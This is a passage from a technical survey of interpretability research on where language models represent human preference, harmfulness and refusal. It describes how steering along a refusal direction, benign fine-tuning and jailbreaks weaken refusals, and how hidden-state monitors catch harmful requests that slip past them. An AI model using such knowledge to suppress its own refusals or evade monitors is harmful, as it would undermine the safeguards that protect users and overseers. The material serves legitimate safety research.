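| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
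| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |

The probes' scores depend far more on the dataset than on the model. Preference tuning changed every score by less than three points, so most of what the probes read was already present after pretraining. Nectar's high scores may partly reflect length, because the probes' errors on that dataset tended to involve replies of different lengths.

Preference information that could be read from a model also didn't always show up in its answers. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked an instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to judge the Nectar pairs in words, it was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Qwen3-14B was right 89.9% of the time on the same task, but only 47.2% on HH-RLHF.

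*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) gives a more precise figure for HH-RLHF. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. A linear probe on the average hidden state after the last pass identified the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. A regression on the replies' lengths and the sizes of their hidden states reached 52.9%. Using all four passes together didn't improve on the last pass alone, with an accuracy of 60.6%. Kirin compared passes and not layers, so the results don't show where among the 48 layers the preference becomes readable.

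These numbers come from the paper's third version, of November 2026. The first, from April, reported 95.2% for a small network that compared two replies and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin has since traced both to errors in the evaluation:

- **Order of the replies.** The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. In a rerun, swapping the order cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%. Averaging its scores over both orders gives 64.7%.
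- **Mirrored pairs.** The linear probe's data included both d and −d for every pair, and a random split often put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data, where the probe got it right automatically.

The second version made the opposite mistake and reported 56.5%. It cut off the end of long conversations, which is where the two replies differ. This and a few genuine duplicates left 649 of the 8,000 pairs with identical inputs, and the scoring counted all of them as errors.

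Kirin also withdrew the evidence for the first version's main conclusion, that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies and not as a property of each one. That evidence was a probe of single replies that scored 21.75%, far below chance. Another leak between training and test data caused that result. A linear probe could not have answered the question anyway, because scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each one and subtracting. Two small nonlinear networks were a fairer test. The one given both replies together scored 0.7 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4.

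The mirrored-pair error is worth keeping in mind when reading Sinha and colleagues, who ran the broadest comparison of layers. They took three small instruction-tuned models, trained each one further with six preference-tuning methods, and probed every layer using 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs:

| Model | Layers | Best layer before | Best layer after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
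| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 19 | 18–22 | 76.6% | 76.6–92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 11 | 11–25 | 84.4% | 78.6–95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 24 | 20–25 | 89.0% | 84.7–97.0% |

Before the extra training, the best layers were 39% to 67% of the way through the models. Most training methods moved them little, but two moved Llama's best layer much later. KTO, which learns from replies individually marked good or bad, moved it to layer 24, and ORPO, which combines imitation with preference training, moved it to layer 25. ORPO also cut Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so its result comes from a badly damaged model. Small shifts probably mean nothing, since PPO, the classic reinforcement-learning method, moved Qwen's best layer from 24 to 22 while accuracy stayed at 89.0%.

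The accuracies are surprisingly high. For Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, Sinha and colleagues report 84.4% before the extra training, while Galatolo and Beloucif found 60% to 62% for the same model family. Sinha and colleagues used 8,000 training pairs rather than 500, which would explain some of the difference. The error that Kirin found may also contribute, because Sinha and colleagues entered every pair twice too, and their paper does not state that both copies stayed in the same cross-validation fold. If the copies were split between folds, accuracy partly measures how easily the probe can memorise pairs at each layer, and the layer with the highest accuracy may not be where preference is clearest. The pairs also came from the same dataset as the tuning data, so the scores of up to 97% after KTO may reflect labels that the model had already learned.

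### Why low accuracy makes location hard to measure

A probe's accuracy on HH-RLHF can exceed the 63% agreement between annotators. Kirin's nonlinear network for single replies reached 64.9%, with a 95% interval starting at 63.8%. Galatolo and Beloucif instead treat annotator agreement as a ceiling and argue that an accuracy of about 60% is close to it.

Two noisy judges agree with each other less often than either agrees with the truth. Suppose each is right with probability a and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

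a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63, so a ≈ 0.755

Under these assumptions, a perfect judge of the underlying preference would match about 75% of the labels. A linear probe matches 61.5%, so another layer or another kind of probe could do better.

Label noise also shrinks the differences between layers. With a = 0.755, a probe whose true accuracy is t will have a measured accuracy of

0.755t + 0.245(1 − t) = 0.245 + 0.51t

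A measured accuracy of 61.5% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 73%. If one layer is truly four points more accurate than another, its measured lead will be only about two points.

Such small leads require a lot of data. The distance from chance to Kirin's result is 11.5 points, so a layer with nine-tenths of the best layer's advantage would score just 1.15 points lower. If exactly one of the two layers is right on 10% of the pairs, a gap of 1.15 points equals two standard errors at about 3,000 test pairs:

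2 × √(0.1 / 3000) = 0.0115

A few hundred pairs from HH-RLHF may be enough to show that the middle layers work better than the first few, but not to identify a single best layer. A sharp peak in such a small sample is more likely to be noise than a real difference between layers.

### Patching between a base model and its tuned version

Activation patching can also compare two versions of the same model. The researcher runs the same text through a base model and its tuned version, replaces the base model's hidden states after one layer with those of the tuned model, and lets the base model's remaining layers finish the computation. The outcome is the change in the margin

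Δ = log p(preferred reply) − log p(rejected reply)

If the margin rises, the base model has moved towards the reply people preferred. Repeating this at every layer gives a causal profile of the model.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied this method to Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, using 80 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The effect was largest in the middle of the model. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to try to predict the size of the effect from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer. Of the 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. Chaudhury concluded that a single mid-layer bottleneck governs alignment, at least in some language models.

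The LASSO result gives little support to that conclusion. Chaudhury presents it as a link between layer 8 and reward gains, but the coefficient is −0.18, so larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains. The other 15 layers may still matter despite their zero coefficients, because distances at neighbouring layers probably rise and fall together, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated variables and drops the rest. With only 80 pairs, a different sample might well have kept layer 7 or 9.

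The patching result is hard to interpret. If the patch covers every token, replacing the hidden states after layer 8 brings in the combined effect of all the tuned layers up to that point. Patching after the last layer recreates nearly the whole tuned model, with only the final steps taken from the base model. If that patch had a small effect, tuning would have barely changed the margin overall, and a large effect in the middle would mean that the hybrid favours the preferred replies much more strongly than the tuned model does. That could be a side effect of joining two mismatched halves. The change in the effect from each layer to the next would be a better estimate of what one layer adds.

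The size of the effect is another warning sign. In a follow-up test at layer 9, the average effect of the full patch was 160.3, apparently in units of log-probability. That would multiply the odds between the two replies by about e¹⁶⁰, an implausibly large change in preference. Damage to the model could produce a number like this, because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens. If a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 2 and the rejected reply is 80 tokens longer, the margin rises by 160 even though the model has gained no preference. Dividing by the number of tokens would help rule this out, but the paper's formula doesn't do that.

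Some of Chaudhury's other tests suggest a real effect. Hidden states from preferred replies raised the margin and those from rejected replies lowered it, which general damage would not obviously explain. But hidden states recorded while a model reads a reply also contain information about that reply's words, and this alone could make the same reply more likely.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two models comes from preference training. In one place the paper says the tuned model was trained on supervised examples, and in another it labels the model DPO, a method that trains on preference pairs. Either way, instruction tuning also changes a model's tone, format and ability to follow directions. The experiment supports a considerably narrower claim than the one in the title, namely that in one small model, hidden states from the middle of the tuned version shifted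 the margin most on 80 pairs.

### Similarity that grows with depth

A result from January 2026 seems to favour the last layers instead. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared a model's hidden states across prompt-reply examples. On average, the states were more similar for two examples with the same preference label than for two with different labels, and the gap widened with depth. They concluded that deep layers capture human preferences well, and designed a reward model that uses another model's last hidden states.

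A growing similarity gap and a probe that peaks mid-depth can both be correct. Similarity depends on all the directions in the hidden state, including large ones that have nothing to do with preference, whereas a probe can ignore these and use only the most informative direction. Suppose each hidden state has just two entries, one the same for every reply and one that depends on preference:

| | Middle layer | Late layer |
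|---|---|---|
| Shared entry | 10 | 3 |
| Preference entry | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Standard deviation of noise in the preference entry | 0 | 1 |
| Gap in average cosine similarity | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Probe accuracy on single replies | 100% | 84% |

The similarity gap is eight times as large at the late layer because the shared entry is smaller there, but the probe does worse because the preference entry is noisier. Real hidden states are far more complicated, but the example shows why a widening gap isn't enough to conclude that the last layer is the best place for a linear reward head. Testing this would require fitting a probe at every layer of the same model, on the same replies.

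In the probe studies, preference remained readable in the late layers. Accuracy fell only slowly in Gemma and fell slightly or stayed level in Qwen3-0.6B, while the accuracy of Maiya and colleagues' supervised probes stayed level to the end. The disagreement over the best layer to read is therefore mostly about a few points of accuracy, measured on data similar to the training set. The disagreement over where to intervene is larger. In Gemma, steering the task tokens worked at layer 23 and hardly at all beyond layer 35, although preference remained readable almost to the end.

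## Where harmfulness is recognised and where refusal is decided

Refusal is easy to observe, so researchers have run more causal tests on it than on human preference. It is also easy to confuse with harmfulness, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might therefore track harmfulness, refusal or both. To find out which, researchers need requests where harmfulness and refusal don't match, such as a harmful request that the model answers.

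### The refusal direction

Most later work builds on a measurement by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer l and token position i, they computed

r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over harmful prompts − mean of h(l, i) over harmless prompts

Arditi and colleagues used the difference-of-means probe from the discussion of methods to look for a direction that affects refusal. They computed a candidate direction at each layer for each template token, the tokens that a chat format places between the user's request and the model's answer. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens therefore has 160 candidates. They kept the one that most strongly affected refusals in a validation set, provided that it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts.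 In 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, changing the hidden states along this single direction largely controlled whether the model refused.

The chosen directions came from depths ranging from 26% of the way through Llama-2 70B to 78% of the way through Qwen 72B, with a median of 56%. Size doesn't explain the spread, since these two models are almost the same size. In 9 of the 13 models, the direction came from the last template token.

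Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might only represent a word that often begins a refusal, such as "I". We therefore can't tell from this range of depths whether refusal can also be controlled near the output. The depths could also vary this much if many neighbouring layers worked about equally well.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of requests with too little detail. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction can therefore be enough to change refusals without fully describing how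 the model represents them.

### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

The formula for the refusal direction compares harmful prompts with harmless ones and ignores what the model did with them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the model's behaviour. They took the harmful requests that a model refused as one cluster of hidden states and the harmless requests that it answered as another. Then they checked which cluster the exceptions lay closer to:

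| Exception | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the request's last token, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the template's last token, just before the answer, they grouped by whether the model refused. Both tokens can draw on the whole request, so the difference comes from what the model has computed at each. The team's forum post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports that none of the neighbouring tokens they checked showed the harmfulness pattern.

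Zhao and colleagues define a harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the request's last token. According to their conference slides, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) extends the comparison to reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and reports a cosine of 0.16, or an angle of about 81 degrees.

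A low cosine similarity between directions computed at two different tokens is weak evidence that they represent different concepts, because a model could represent the same judgment along different directions at different positions. A high cosine can also mislead. Reblitz-Richardson computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the last token of the request in GPT-OSS and found a cosine of 0.977, but the two sets of prompts overlapped so heavily that the directions were almost bound to match.

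The stronger evidence is a causal test that Zhao and colleagues call reply inversion. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not change it.

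The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer unchanged. Harmful requests are a more informative test. The correct answer for them is "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues show that adding the refusal direction changes it to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The direction seems to favour negative words even when that answer means the request is harmless.

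A commenter on the team's post objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by making refusal words more likely, and that it would be worth studying whether models also represent the broader idea of declining.

The harmfulness direction's own causal effect has proved less reliable. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering with it flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and, initially, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a stricter test on Llama, which matched the size of the change and compared it with a random direction, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues, who used other models, but a steering result without such a control may reflect the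 size of the change more than its direction.

### What refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether refusal draws on a model's wider moral judgments, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests to OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The test swapped hidden states between the two requests in each pair, either in full or only along a few directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. Swapping along 16 such directions reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal.

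Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend more on harm than on morality in general. However, the sample is small, and a 95% interval for the difference between refusal and moral judgment includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures at layer 12 were 85% for refusal and 79% for moral judgment, so the pattern does not hold across models.

The same experiments show roughly where refusal is decided in Llama. Removing harmful content from the hidden state consistently reduced the refusal signal at layers 8 to 14 of 32, but not at layer 16, although adding harmful content there still increased it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is decided before layer 16. The layer-16 comparison used 36 pairs, so the exact layer is uncertain, but the result places at least part of the decision near the middle layers.

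### Attention and MLP stages

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured what attention and the MLPs each add to the residual stream in 18 base models and their Instruct versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Weng and colleagues fitted linear probes for harmfulness to the attention and MLP outputs. Probes on attention outputs had a higher average AUC in all 36 models, and the lead was largest in early layers. An informative output may only repeat what the residual stream already contains, so they also probed the stream before and after each output was added. Attention in the early layers made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, while the MLPs added almost nothing or made separation slightly worse.

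For refusal, they applied the model's unembedding to intermediate hidden states and compared the scores of two sets of words:

refusal evidence = ln Σ e^(score of refusal word) − ln Σ e^(score of compliance word)

A part's contribution is the evidence after its output minus the evidence before. To calculate the harm-selective contribution, Weng and colleagues averaged this difference over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. An MLP that raises the evidence by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones has a harm-selective contribution of 2.5. Summed over layers, the MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 Instruct models.

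Post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into a chat model, changed the refusal stage far more than the harmfulness stage. Harmfulness was already decodable in the base models, and post-training did not systematically raise the AUC. The MLPs' contribution to refusal rose in every pair of base and chat models, and the median share of their positive contributions coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. The MLPs also became more selective for refusal words over control vocabularies, with the ratio rising from 1.10 to 4.20.

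Reblitz-Richardson's evidence on training supports the same conclusion. In OLMo-3, the base model's nearest equivalent to the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the finished model's, so post-training must have built most of it. Post-training may also strengthen the effect of harmfulness directions. The exploratory post *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* found that directions from late in pretraining steered the finished model modestly, while those from any stage of post-training worked much better.

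In six Qwen models that reason before answering, harmfulness stayed decodable throughout the reasoning. The MLPs' contribution to refusal was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the answer. When the models answered without reasoning, the contribution was similar, at 13.9.

Refusal appears to be decided in late layers partly because of how it was measured. The unembedding reads the final hidden state, so it may miss a refusal decision that an earlier layer represents in another form. The base and Instruct models also received differently formatted prompts. When Weng and colleagues used the same input and position for both, the MLPs' contribution still rose in all six pairs tested, but its distribution across layers varied.

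Reblitz-Richardson attributes only 38% of the refusal signal in OLMo-3 and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B to the MLPs. Those figures describe contributions to the refusal direction at an intermediate layer, while Weng and colleagues measured support for refusal words up to the output. The figures seem to contradict the title of Weng and colleagues' paper, but both results can hold if attention supplies much of an earlier decision and late MLPs turn it into words. In a causal test that fits this account, Weng and colleagues changed attention outputs in earlier layers, which shifted the final refusal evidence. Restoring the later MLP outputs removed much more of the shift than restoring the later attention outputs.

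### The disputed safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a small set of consecutive middle layers as crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. It proposes freezing those layers during fine-tuning to preserve safety.

At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity of last-token hidden states between pairs of normal prompts, and between normal and malicious prompts. The two similarities are almost equal in the first few layers, then separate quickly over a band of middle layers, after which the gap levels off. To find exactly where the band starts and ends, the researchers scaled the weights in candidate ranges of layers and counted how many harmless but alarmingly worded questions the model then refused. They assumed that scaling a safety layer changes this number most.

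*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, February 2026) repeated both steps on the same four models. The similarity curves separated in much the same layers for each of ten different sets of harmful prompts.

The exact boundaries did not replicate. Across three sets of harmless questions, the possible upper ends of the band were layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 of 32 in Llama 2, and layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. A small Gemma model gave a curve too smooth to show a clear boundary. Li and colleagues also failed to reproduce some of the original refusal counts. They lacked the original code for classifying answers, but the GPT-4 judge they used instead agreed closely with a human reader.

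The middle band therefore appears repeatedly in the similarity curves, but it doesn't have the sharp edges that would make it a separate safety module. The curves can't show that these layers recognise harm, because malicious and normal prompts from different datasets also differ in topic and style, and the last token may reflect refusal as well. After the band, the gap stays level, which means only that later layers preserve the difference.

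Li and colleagues ran a similar check on three methods that look for safety-related weights, neurons or small matrices added during fine-tuning. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one, so identical results would give 1. For the weight and neuron methods, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after they removed components that also mattered for ordinary prompts.

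Overlap across all ten datasets is a strict standard. If each dataset independently found 95% of a true region and nothing else, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the region would appear in all ten results. The higher overlaps are therefore compatible with a stable core, but the lower ones are a good reason to doubt any safety region found with a single dataset. The overlap test concerns a model's weights, so it doesn't show that directions in its hidden states are equally unstable.

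### Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals, even when the data contain nothing harmful. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or still represents it but refuses less often.

In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested the two explanations in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were three sets of general instructions and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), the mathematics problems in GSM8K and the medical questions in MedQA. They fine-tuned most versions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For eighteen versions,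 they updated all the weights.

Before the fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe at every layer of each model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned models, with another 288 requests of each kind. Reusing the probes tests whether a model still represents harmfulness in the same way, whereas newly fitted probes would show only that the information was still present somewhere.

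The AUC was nearly 1 in almost every case, which can hide a large change in the distance between the classes. Cao and colleagues therefore measured separation as

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

If the scores are normally distributed, d′ values of 8 and 4 both give an AUC above 0.99. Retention is the fine-tuned model's d′ divided by the original model's, or the share of the separation that remains after fine-tuning.

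In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The median retention was:

| What the probe read | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, request's last token | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness, template's last token | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, template's last token, refitted probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |
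| Length of the request, template's last token | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in every model, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the template's last token, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. Where refusal had weakened, the probe at this token, with its original threshold, missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

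Across all 138 models, those whose compliance rose more tended to have lower retention at the template's last token (rank correlation −0.87). On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful one is 1, the harmful requests that a weakened model complied with had a median position of 0.39 at that token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the request's last token, the ones it complied with were still at 0.95.

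The last row of the table is a control. Fine-tuning trains the model to begin its answers differently, and the model computes an answer's first word at the template's last token, so some change there is inevitable. The probe for length also lost separation, but it lost less than the harmfulness probe where refusal had weakened and more where refusal had survived, so a general change at this token can't explain the whole pattern. The refitted probe recovered part of the loss, which means some of the harmfulness information had only changed form.

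Cao and colleagues did not edit the hidden states, so the movement may accompany weaker refusals without causing them. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which partly explains the near-perfect scores, and the probes did worse on requests from new sources. Even so, the contrast between the two tokens remained in length-matched and out-of-source tests. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar dissociation, in which fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed how the models represented harm.

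### Reading safety from hidden states

A model that complies with a harmful request may therefore still represent it as harmful, so a monitor that reads the hidden states can catch cases that a refusal rate would miss. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, from clusters of hidden states at the request's last token. It correctly identified 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

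Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, mainly weaken the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal fairly strong. Others leave both weak, so reading hidden states doesn't guarantee detection either. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal should do better against attacks that mainly suppress refusal.

Which token a probe reads can also change the explanation for excessive refusal. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted probes at the last input token of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes separated malicious from ordinary prompts, but grouped harmless prompts that models tend to refuse with the malicious ones. They concluded that the models can't effectively distinguish these prompts from malicious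 ones. But Zhao and colleagues found refusal at the last input token, so the probes may have detected the coming refusal rather than a judgment that the prompt was harmful.

Cao and colleagues tried both positions on the original models, using harmful requests from new sources and harmless ones written to look harmful:

| Position of the probe | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful-looking harmless requests flagged |
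|---|---|---|
| Request's last token | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Template's last token | 97–99% | 47–83% |

They interpret the second row as a sign that the template's last token reflects an inclination to refuse, but the difference could largely be due to the choice of threshold. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the midpoints of these ranges imply that the two groups are about 1.6 standard deviations apart at either token. The request's last token gives fewer false alarms here but misses more than half of the harmful requests, so a monitor would need a new threshold for such data.

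### Depths and token positions

The figures below come from different models and methods, so they don't form a single timeline:

| Judgment or signal | Evidence | Relative depth | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness becomes easier to separate | Probes before and after each attention output, 36 base and Instruct models (Weng and colleagues) | Mostly early layers | Last input token |
| Harmfulness survives fine-tuning | Frozen probes, 138 versions of eight chat models (Cao and colleagues) | Every layer; main figures from 0.50 to 0.95 | Request's last token |
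| Normal and malicious prompts diverge | Similarity curves, four chat models (Li and colleagues) | Middle layers, with no reliable upper end | Last input token |
| Refusal responds to a change of direction | Causal test, 13 chat models (Arditi and colleagues) | 0.26 to 0.78, from a search that stopped at 0.80 | Template tokens, usually the last |
| Refusal stops responding consistently to the removal of harm | Swapped hidden states, Llama-3.1-8B (Reblitz-Richardson) | Between about 0.44 and 0.50 | Template token before the answer |
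| Signal at the template changes as refusal weakens | Frozen probes, the same 138 versions (Cao and colleagues) | From 0.30 to 0.69 onwards, depending on the model | Template's last token |
| Refusal words gain support | Unembedding applied to MLP outputs, 18 Instruct models (Weng and colleagues) | 64% of positive MLP contributions in the last quarter | Just before the answer |

The depth at which harmfulness is recognised also varies with the prompts, as Balani and Panda's comparison with XSTest showed. All the positions in the table come before the reply, whereas a reward head reads the end of the reply. *HARC* (2026) extends the work to replies with a fine-tuning method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions at both prompt and reply tokens. The depths in the table still apply only to prompts, so a researcher who wants to score the harmlessness of replies would have to repeat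 the layer search on reply tokens.

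## What reward-model training does to the location of preference

Most of the models discussed so far generate replies. Turning one into a reward model usually means retraining the whole backbone, so the layers where preference was easiest to read before retraining may not be the best ones to read afterwards.

### Scoring a middle layer with the final head

The sum that splits a reward into one contribution per attention part and one per MLP can also stop early. Stopping after layer l gives the score that the final head would assign to that layer's hidden state:

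w·h_l + b = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attention_k + w·MLP_k) + b, summed over layers k = 1 to l

Nadaf calls this running total the Reward Lens. It equals the actual reward at the last layer. It works like Weng and colleagues' measure of refusal evidence, but uses the reward head in place of the unembedding.

For a pair of replies, the useful quantity is the gap between their running totals:

gap_l = w·(h_l of the preferred reply − h_l of the rejected reply)

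If both replies end in the same token, the embedding term cancels along with b, so the gap starts at zero and each layer contributes to it. Nadaf recorded the half-gap depth, which is the relative depth at which the gap first reached half its final value. For example, if the final gap is 6.4 and the gap first reaches 3.2 at layer 29 of 32, the half-gap depth is 29/32, or about 0.91.

Nadaf measured this in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and in ArmoRM, another 32-layer reward model built on Llama. ArmoRM has 19 heads, each predicting one kind of rating, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and a small network that weights them according to the prompt. The test data were about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models:

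| Quality | Skywork: half-gap depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: half-gap depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Nadaf concludes that Skywork's preference forms near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its many heads. A simpler explanation may be that when ArmoRM's final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer is enough to reach half of it. In the table, ArmoRM's half-gap depth rises in the same order as its final gap, as we would expect if this were happening. Nadaf also used the average of the 19 heads' weight vectors, whereas ArmoRM's actual score weights the heads differently for each prompt.

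The size of the hidden states may affect the results for both models. Hidden states usually grow in norm as layers add to them. A reward model normalises the final hidden state before passing it to the reward head, but Nadaf's formula does not normalise the earlier ones, so part of the late rise in the gap may reflect larger norms rather than clearer preferences.

### Why a late gap is compatible with readable middle layers

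Even a perfectly measured half-gap depth would not show where preference first becomes readable. The Reward Lens looks along only one direction, the one that the head uses at the end. Suppose each hidden state has two entries. A middle layer holds the preference in the first entry, and a late layer then writes a copy into the second, which is the only entry the final head reads:

| | Middle layer | Final layer |
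|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Rejected reply | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Gap for a refitted probe, w = (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Gap for the final head, w = (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

In this example, a probe fitted at the middle layer separates the replies perfectly, while the Reward Lens gives a gap of zero there. The half-gap depth would be in the late layers, even though the preference is fully readable halfway through. A developer could put a new head on the middle layer without losing accuracy, but moving the old head there without refitting it would produce a useless reward model.

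A real network could do something similar because its layers can use different directions for the same information. In Gemma-3-27B, preference probes from early layers were nearly perpendicular to those from late layers. A flat Reward Lens curve in the middle layers is therefore only weak evidence against putting a reward head there. Fitting a probe at each layer would test this directly.

Earlier layers of a trained reward model can also affect the reward. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, studied a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The post examined features at six layers between layer 2 and layer 20, removed some of those features, and ran the rest of the model to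 see how the reward changed.

Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward of one preferred reply from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about France's capital raised its reward, and removing four related features undid part of the increase. The reward therefore depends on information already present in the model at these layers. But the examples come from the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, and many of the features concern superficial habits such as including web addresses, so the examples show little about how the model scores two careful replies.

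### Contributions and causal effects

The contributions that the Reward Lens adds up need not match causal effects, as Nadaf's swapping test on one helpfulness pair already suggested. Nadaf ran the same test for two more qualities and for ArmoRM. These are the rank correlations between the size of a part's contribution and the effect of swapping its output between the two replies:

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
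|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A useful measure of importance should have given clearly positive correlations. But each row uses only one pair of replies per model, so although the 64 parts give enough points to calculate a correlation, we can't tell whether another pair would give the same result.

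The two measurements also cover different tokens. A part's contribution is what it writes at the last token, where the reward head reads. Nadaf's swap replaces the part's output at every token, which helps explain the large effect of the first layer's MLP. By contrast, a late MLP's output at earlier tokens can affect the reward only through the few attention parts that come after it. Swapping outputs at the last token alone would make a fairer comparison.

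The last MLP provides a check on the calculation, because swapping its output should change the score by the difference between its contributions to the two replies, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60, more than any other part, yet swapping the late MLPs had almost no effect. If 5.60 is the contribution to one reply's score, the MLP must add nearly the same amount to the other, and its large contribution has little to do with the preference. If 5.60 is the difference between the replies, the two results contradict each other and one of them is probably wrong.

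The correctness pair is weak evidence that the middle layers matter. In Skywork, attention in layers 9, 11 and 14 (counting from 0) had the largest effects. These layers are at roughly 30% to 45% of the model's depth, close to where preference becomes readable in some ordinary models. Repeating the test on a few hundred pairs would show whether this pattern is typical.

### Probes on trained reward models

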